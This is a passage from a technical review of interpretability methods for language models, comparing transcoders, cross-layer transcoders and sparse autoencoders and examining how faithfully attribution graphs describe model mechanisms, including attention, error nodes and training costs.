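Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one MLP with that of a transcoder or an SAE and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and, for lack of computing power, used the same one for the SAEs. Better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. The researchers also replaced only one MLP at a time, so the results don't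 show how errors build up across layers.

To compare interpretability, they shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and looked at the text that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which network the feature came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, with 16 among the interpretable SAE features and 6 among the transcoder features.

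Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model do the rating, which allowed them to test about 500 features per network. For each feature, the open model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short passages in which the feature was active, from weakly to strongly, and wrote an explanation. The same model then had to use the explanation in three tests:

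- In detection, it judged whether the feature was active in a new passage.
- In fuzzing, it saw a passage with some tokens highlighted and judged whether these were the ones that activated the feature.
- In simulation, it predicted how active the feature was at each token.

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two tests. Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term to the usual output:

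output = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Sx

The idea is that the learned matrix S handles the part of the MLP that behaves linearly and leaves the features to do the rest. With 32 active features, the results were:

| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
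| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders scored 4 to 12 percentage points higher in fuzzing and 4 to 11 higher in detection. Their simulation scores were also higher, for example 0.44 versus 0.35 on Gemma. The two kinds of network preserved information for simple classifiers about equally well. They were also about equally prone to absorption, in which a specific feature such as "the word lion" stops a general one such as "starts with L" from activating.

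Paulo and colleagues tested ordinary transcoders only on Pythia 160M, where they were almost as interpretable as skip transcoders but raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.79% respectively. (Oddly, the ordinary transcoder got worse with more active features, which may just be noise from training.) The gain in interpretability therefore seems to come from the training objective, and the skip transcoders' lower loss from the skip connection. But the skip connection's matrix, S, is dense and has no features, so some of the improvement happens in a part of the transcoder that nobody has interpreted.

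All three tests also measure only when a transcoder feature is active, not what it adds to the MLP's output. A feature with a perfect score for detecting Dallas could still add something unintelligible.

In a small model whose true features are known, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that transcoders recovered the features' true output directions better than SAEs did. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for transcoders and 0.47 for SAEs, where 1 is a perfect match.

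### Results for Anthropic's models

Ameisen and colleagues measured transcoders that replace every MLP. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. That is about five for each of the model's 17 MLPs, which seems very few. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features, even though the CLT had three times as many features in total. They aimed for L0 values in the low hundreds because they found the resulting graphs interpretable, so the sparsity level partly reflects their judgement.

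An average error of 11.5% was enough to change the replacement model's top token on half of the test prompts. The 50% figure is not an estimate for ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, on which almost any replacement would agree with the original. It also leaves out tokens that the original got wrong, on which agreement may well be lower.

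CLTs did better than PLTs on this test, on reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and on two interpretability measures that used a language model as judge. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

The paper's best-known figures on attribution graphs come from individual examples. Both transcoders had 10 million features:

| Measure | CLT | PLT | Prompt |
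|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |

Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the graph scores over 260 prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change, while adding features had large but diminishing returns.

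A rough calculation using path length explains why the two graphs have such different replacement scores when their completeness scores are nearly the same. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features and a path has 2.3 steps, the share that gets through the whole path without error is 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. With 78% and 3.7 steps, it is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. These are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

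So the CLT's higher replacement score probably comes mostly from having fewer steps, and only a little from explaining each step better. If the original model passes a concept through several MLPs, as it may on the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT scores higher for leaving those steps out.

Pruning lowers the scores further. In the acronym graph described earlier, pruning from 236 nodes to 137 reduced completeness by only 0.04, but pruning to the default of 55 reduced it by another 0.13. At 27 nodes, completeness was 0.58. The default setting therefore goes past the point where pruning reduces completeness only slightly, but few people would want to read a graph with 137 nodes.

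### Tests by several organisations on GPT-2 and Llama

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint set of replications, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and compared the transcoders' replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave the PLTs about 131,000 features per layer and the CLTs about 33,000, so both had a similar number of parameters.

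CLTs generally performed better, but the researchers described the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". Anthropic's example, with scores of 0.61 and 0.37, suggests a larger gap. However, that example compares transcoders with the same number of features, so the CLT has several times as many parameters. The model is also deeper than GPT-2, so the PLT's errors can build up over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues had also compared the two using the same amount of training compute, and found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others.

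Skip connections were less useful for attribution graphs than Paulo and colleagues had hoped. On GPT-2, they lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs but did not improve the replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. The reconstruction error is calculated with the whole linear term included, but the replacement score counts only the part of that term that comes from earlier features. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, though less than switching to a CLT.

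The researchers also fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to make the whole replacement model's predictions more like GPT-2's. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and hardly changed the reconstruction error. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the attribution graphs explained a little less. The researchers tried only one way of fine-tuning, and said that a different balance between the two training objectives might work better.

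Lindsey and colleagues had more success working out how much sparsity should come from training and how much from pruning. A researcher who wants a graph with 20 features per token could train a transcoder to use 20, or train one that uses more and prune the extra ones. They found it best to train with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have.

### CLT-Forge and Cross-Layer TopK

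By 2026, academic groups could train CLTs for models with a billion parameters. In March of that year, Draye and colleagues reported that CLTs trained with their CLT-Forge library explained 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The replacement scores were about 0.8 and the completeness scores about 0.95.

In November, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The group, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, wanted a better way to set how many features are active in each layer. The usual JumpReLU method controls this only indirectly, through a penalty, while TopK gives every layer the same number even though some layers are much harder to reproduce. With 10 active features per layer, the FVU was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

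Cross-Layer TopK instead keeps 360 features per token across the whole model, choosing those with the highest product of activation and combined decoder length. In training, the CLT learned to use about 14 features in layer 16 and an average of fewer than one in layer 36. The table compares this CLT with three others of the same size, using graph scores averaged over 100 prompts. BatchTopK applies one limit to each batch of tokens during training, and has to use estimated thresholds afterwards.

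| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK with 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK improved modestly on ordinary TopK. It reproduced 27 of the 36 layers better and the last nine worse, and it lowered the FVU of the hardest layers by less than two percentage points. The larger gap between it and JumpReLU may be partly due to how the JumpReLU CLT was tuned. In that CLT, 41% of features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions. Lindsey and colleagues had warned that badly tuned JumpReLU CLTs end up with many such dead features, though JumpReLU worked best in their own tests on GPT-2.

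Larger CLTs would reproduce a model more accurately, but the improvement would be slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the FVU by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the trend for the total number of features continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation, because they tested only a fourfold range.

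These results can't be ranked across papers. Draye and colleagues' transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained and had replacement scores of about 0.8. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders had a similar error and a score of 0.62, while those for Anthropic's 18-layer model had less than half the error but a score of 0.61 on its example prompt. The models differ in depth, and errors can enter at more points in a deeper model. The prompts also differ in difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues followed Anthropic in leaving out easy tokens, and also excluded common tokens and tokens already in the prompt. A graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", one of the examples from CLT-Forge, is a much easier test.

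Even within the table, a transcoder with higher error can produce a better graph. JumpReLU had the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use transcoders. It splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. On a very small model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than PLTs or CLTs trained in the standard way, and the features were about as interpretable. The method also works on attention layers. How it would compare on a model the size of Qwen3-8B is unknown.

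### What it costs to train them

CLTs are often much larger than the models they describe. The one that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and each encoder or decoder vector has 2,048 numbers. Every layer has one set of encoders, plus a set of decoders for its own layer and each later one, and each set contains about 134 million numbers. The 16 sets of encoders and 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 sets of decoders have about 20 billion parameters in total, while Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.2 billion. PLTs with the same number of features would need 32 sets, or about 4 billion parameters.

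The number of decoder sets grows with the square of the number of layers, so the parameter count rises quickly with depth. By the same count, the CLTs for Qwen3-8B have about 94 billion parameters, although they have only half as many features per layer.

Training takes several times more memory than storing the parameters. Lindsey and colleagues found that they could store each parameter in 16 bits, but that the optimiser keeps two running averages per parameter, and each average generally needed 32 bits. That comes to 10 bytes per parameter, or about 200 gigabytes for the Llama CLT, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Researchers therefore have to split a CLT across several chips, which then spend much of their time exchanging data. PLTs avoid most of this because researchers can train them a few layers at a time.

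Storage is another obstacle, because training requires the input and output of every MLP for every token. For Llama 3.2 1B, this is 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, and Lindsey and colleagues put the total for a billion tokens at more than 130 terabytes. Most groups instead compute activations during training and keep a small, constantly refilled buffer. CLT-Forge can compress stored activations, which reduced the cache for a run of 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4. However, the compression adds an error of 12.5% to the activations the CLT learns from.

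The computing time is more manageable. The Llama CLT took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours, in line with the 210 that Ameisen and colleagues had estimated for a model twice the size. A simple implementation wastes most of its arithmetic, because it multiplies every decoder by its feature's activation even though nearly all activations are zero. Both recent projects skip the inactive features. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by doing this and dividing the work better among 128 chips. They said the amount of computing required had still kept them from training larger CLTs.

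### Neurons as a cheaper alternative

Ameisen and colleagues had found that the neurons a model already has did clearly worse than transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got a different result with a small change. In each MLP, they kept only the most active neurons, typically about 50, and trained a single matrix to correct the output. Without the matrix, the FVU on the open model Gemma 3 4B was above 100%, which is worse than always returning the average. With it, the neurons still reproduced the MLPs' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, as measured by FVU, but they reproduced the model's predictions more accurately, as measured by KL divergence. They found the same pattern in other models.

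They concluded that part of what transcoders learn to reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible, and it would mean that a low FVU is less informative than it seems. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correction matrix was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct. The fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 had shown that transcoders can improve a lot on KL divergence when trained for it.

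Transcoders still did better than neurons on some other measures. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 features were active, although transcoders trained with TopK did not. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so over their full range of activations. The clearest difference was in detecting specific two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases tested, the transcoder feature that best predicted the phrase was also most strongly activated by it, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

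Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with encoders and decoders that point in nearly the same directions as the neuron's own. Across 13 open transcoders, these copies typically accounted for around half of feature activations in the later layers. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random starting point. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the second run. In a dictionary of a million, only 22,000 did, or about 2%, though these accounted for 14% of activations.

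Two training runs can therefore produce mostly different features, and this would not show up in FVU or the graph scores. The choice of transcoder can also affect experiments on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied one steering procedure with several publicly available CLTs. The largest relative effects differed by a factor of more than a million, and the differences depended on the CLT rather than the model. Some of that range comes from dividing by tiny starting probabilities, but the absolute probabilities also differed widely. They were at most 0.000005 with one group of CLTs and between 0.48 and 0.85 with another.

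## Tests of whether the graphs show the real mechanism

An attribution graph lets researchers predict the effect of changing part of the model. If the original model reacts differently, the graph describes some other mechanism, even if nearly all of the graph's influence runs through features. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who studied neurons as an alternative to transcoder features, likewise hold that a change to the replacement model should have the same effect as a change to the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in several ways and found that the predictions were fairly accurate close to the change and much less accurate further away.

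### Anthropic's perturbation tests

The researchers switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph was the best predictor of this change, ahead of the weight of its direct edge to the output and of its activation. The indirect paths in a graph therefore contain information about which features matter.

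They also tested the links between features, again on 20 prompts. They switched off one feature, recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed, and compared this with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Relatively few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse.

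This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.72 includes direct effects of one feature on the next as well as effects that pass through further features. Direct effects match the graph almost automatically, as with the Texas and say-Austin features, so only the indirect ones really test it. The researchers also compared absolute values, so a link would count as confirmed even if the graph had its sign wrong.

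In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared size of the change in the original model, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Almost all of the error would then come from predicting the wrong direction rather than the wrong size.

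Over several layers, the predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and its predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation divisors are fixed, so they can't grow to dampen a large change as the original model's do. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but they predicted direction slightly less faithfully and made worse errors in size. PLTs did about as well as CLTs overall. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change, but then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

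In many other experiments, suppressing a group of features had the predicted effect, but those experiments are much less demanding, which would explain why they seem to conflict with these results. Researchers usually change several features at once, check only whether later features and the output move in the right direction, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. It can support a claim such as "the Texas features help to produce the answer Austin", but not the individual edge weights.

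SAEs avoid this problem only because they do not model how later layers react, so they make no predictions about those reactions that could be wrong. Steering with an SAE feature can show that the feature affects the output, but not through which intermediate steps.

### A toy model in which the graph skips a step

Perturbation tests can show that two models react differently, but rarely why, because nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by using a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand.

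The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is either 1 or −1. It has to work out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer contains four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1 and e is 0. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

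i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained a PLT and a CLT on the 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the two layers' outputs perfectly. The PLT recovered the two steps, because its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h. The CLT used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes. For example, the feature for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) in effect writes e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 directly to the second layer's output. Another four features handled inputs in which at least one pair was equal.

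A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs causing e, f, g and h, and separately causing i. It would have no error nodes but would be wrong. In the original network, setting e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer makes i zero as well. In the CLT, i would stay at 1 because it doesn't depend on them.

Training for sparsity favours a CLT that takes this shortcut, replacing two steps with one, whenever the reconstruction is equally good. In the loss given earlier, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Two decoders of length 1 have a concatenated length of √2, about 1.41. If γ and all activations are 1, one feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of tanh(1.41), or 0.89, while two features that write to one layer each have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. TopK limits only the number of active features, so a feature's second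 decoder does not count towards the limit.

An obvious fix is to measure each decoder's length separately and add the lengths up, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is about the same as for using two features. This may not be enough, because one researcher who tried a version of it on CLTs for Qwen3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

Eight features can cover the toy model's 16 inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table. The toy model proves that a CLT can skip steps and shows why training might encourage this, but not how often it happens in practice.

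### Skipped steps in real language models

The same researchers looked for signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 small. In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. But Lindsey and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's CLTs, the number of active features generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers.

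On several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the most likely token came from the first two layers. With PLTs, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. This is weak evidence, because a CLT is meant to let early features write to late layers, so the same pattern could appear even if the CLT had merged only harmless repetition.

The strongest evidence comes from a single example, the text of the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B gives "sell" a probability of almost 1. In the PLT graph, this prediction comes from two groups of features, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar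 effect on a licence the researchers made up.

The CLT graph has no counterpart to these verb features. Most of its paths run from features for individual tokens in the first two layers almost directly to the output. A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that the model applies general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text, but from the CLT graph that it simply looks up the licence.

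The researchers acknowledge they can't be certain which account is right. The steering results favour the PLT, since the verb features also affected text the model could not have memorised. But the comparison used only one prompt and one publicly available CLT, and a better-trained CLT might have learned the missing features.

Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated the risk and accepted it because merging repeated steps, like the seven Copenhagen features in a row, makes graphs easier to read. Merging does harm only if the layers in between compute something new, such as using "Copenhagen" to activate "Denmark" instead of just amplifying "Copenhagen". Researchers can test this by cutting the connection between an earlier and a later layer in the original model. The behaviour should survive unless the later layer needs the earlier one's result.

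SAEs trained on each layer separately avoid this failure. To reconstruct the toy network's activations after the first layer, an SAE would have to represent e, f, g and h, though it would not show that they cause i.

### Lookup tables in place of a number code

A graph can also misrepresent the form in which a model stores information. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, where one part of the code grows with the number and other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180. That is the angle for 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Adding the angles gives the last digit of the sum for any two whole numbers.

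Attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features instead of this rule. Each feature handles particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

Some of this follows from how features work. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Let p(1, 4) be the total input to a feature when the model adds 1 and 4. Then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

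because both sides contain the same contributions from 1 and 2 as the first number and from 3 and 4 as the second. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and a CLT needs intermediate features that cover some of the combinations. The model's own neurons face the same restriction. But many neurons acting together could approximate a smooth rotation, whereas the sparsity penalty pushes a CLT to use only a few features on each prompt.

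The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Ameisen and colleagues regard their addition features as high- and low-precision versions of the circular method. They also found features that don't fit a purely circular code, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 95. Still, someone with only the lookup tables would probably not guess that the model had a general rule.

This is partly because each graph traces only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to execution traces, the records of what a program did on one run. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a CLT to GPT-2's well-studied ability to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features were active only if the starting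 year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The resulting picture was looser and more fragmented than the one from earlier work on the same model.

SAEs share this problem, because it comes from dividing a continuous quantity into sparse features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They began with an attribution graph of separate features but ended with a geometric account, in which the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* looked at the same task in open models and found SAE features that each covered a range of positions. The automatically generated labels for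 these features often left out their role in counting.

Sparse features can also split a concept that a person would treat as one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all 12. Larger CLTs had more specific features. Grouping features into supernodes hides this splitting in published diagrams, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

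### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a model attended to one word and not another. For some prompts, that is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" at the earlier position lead to features that promote "Sally" at the end, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared before.

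Earlier research had shown that many models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and look at the token that came after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after it the last time it appeared. Years before, researchers had explained how two-layer models find a name this way, so Ameisen and colleagues thought their method might even count as a step backwards on this prompt.

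The same gap appears with a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features for the letter B in the list of options, but not how it picked that option. The researchers had to search by hand to find three features that respond to correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only guess at how they directed attention to the letter B.

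SAEs likewise can show which concepts are present at "Sally" and at the final "Aunt", but not why an attention head connected the two.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill the gap. Before a model turns them into attention weights, attention scores have a simple form. If x is the activation at the position that is looking for information (the query), and z is the activation at a position it might attend to (the key), a head's score is

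score = xᵀ W z

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. An SAE splits x into features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and z into features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ. The score then splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve a constant or an error

Suppose the query has a "first name" feature with an activation of 2, the key has a "title before a name" feature with an activation of 3, and uᵀWv is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers look only at those with the largest contributions.

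They also need to know which heads to examine, so they calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph. This is impractical with transcoders, because two features can be many layers apart. In a model with 10 heads per layer, a link across five layers can go through any one head or none at each layer, which gives 11⁵ routes, or more than 160,000, without counting detours through other token positions.

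Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to SAEs, training one on the residual stream at every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer and at most one head. They had tried adding features for the attention layers' outputs alongside transcoders, but the errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders.

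On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method showed two stages. At the first "Sally", a query feature for first names matched a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and heads copied the information that this was the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

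For the multiple-choice question, the researchers confirmed that the heads attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. They could change the model's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. These graphs used SAEs, so using SAEs does not eliminate the problem of error nodes.

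Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that treats attention as fixed would not have shown this, because features on "banana" led to both answers and the main difference was in which heads carried them.

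A model converts scores into attention weights by comparing them across all positions, so a position can get a large weight because its own score is high or because the others are low. The method gives the terms for every position, but a person still has to search them to find what lowered the other scores.

### Replacing attention as well

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, kept the transcoders and also replaced the attention layers. Its complete replacement models use low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simple units, only a few of which are active at a time. In the team's earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as SAE features, according to automated scoring, and were better for finding circuits, especially when several of the original attention heads had worked together to compute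 a feature.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each active Lorsa unit has its own node, alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a unit's node shows the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contributed most to its attention. In principle, this combines the linear MLP edges of transcoder graphs with explanations of attention scores like those of Kamath and colleagues. But every replaced layer adds errors, which is why Anthropic had given up on a similar combination. Even with interpretable units and better circuits, a complete replacement model may not react to changes as the original does.

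A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer positions. Across ten graphs, the altered model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attention-based influence. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the altered model, and the original may do the same task differently.

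Researchers can also study attention scores without a large dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the directions that matter to a head for a chosen concept and measures how much of the score they leave unexplained. The method works best when researchers already know which concept to look for.

### Error nodes on unusual prompts

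Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt where many words had scrambled letters and random capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

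This isn't surprising, since a transcoder learns from typical text and the prompt was far from typical. But it is a serious limit, because people investigating a model's failures often start from strange prompts. The problem also occurs outside scrambled text. Lindsey and colleagues reported that in many cases error nodes were too common for them to trace the important circuits.

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained and learn from typical text, but these limitations do more harm in a graph. A researcher can check directly whether an SAE feature for malware is active at one position, even if the rest of the reconstruction is poor. In a graph, a large error at any step can prevent the researcher from tracing what came before it.

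Error nodes don't show when a feature is mislabeled. People or language models write the labels, and Ameisen and colleagues got several wrong even in simple arithmetic. Judging from ordinary text, they took a feature for "6 + 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They noticed only because they could check it against every pair of numbers up to 99, which nobody can do for a feature related to refusal. Labels for SAE features have the same problem.

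### Suppressed features

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the wording of a question and −5 from a feature for familiar people. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive and the graph has no node for it. The graph then shows features that represent facts about the person, but not that the feature for familiar people suppressed the "can't answer" feature.

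Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but with tens of millions of features, it is hard to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one of the two. This approach requires a good guess about what to compare. They also suggested switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones turn on, though this could take a great many runs.

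An SAE's list of active features also leaves out suppressed features, and comparing two prompts helps find them there too. But once researchers have found a suppressed feature, a transcoder graph, unlike the list, can show which features suppressed it.

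## Case studies of particular model behaviours

The best-known results from attribution graphs come from close studies of single prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each, they built graphs for one or a few prompts, labelled the features and grouped them. They then changed whole groups in the original model to test whether the effects matched the graph's predictions. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

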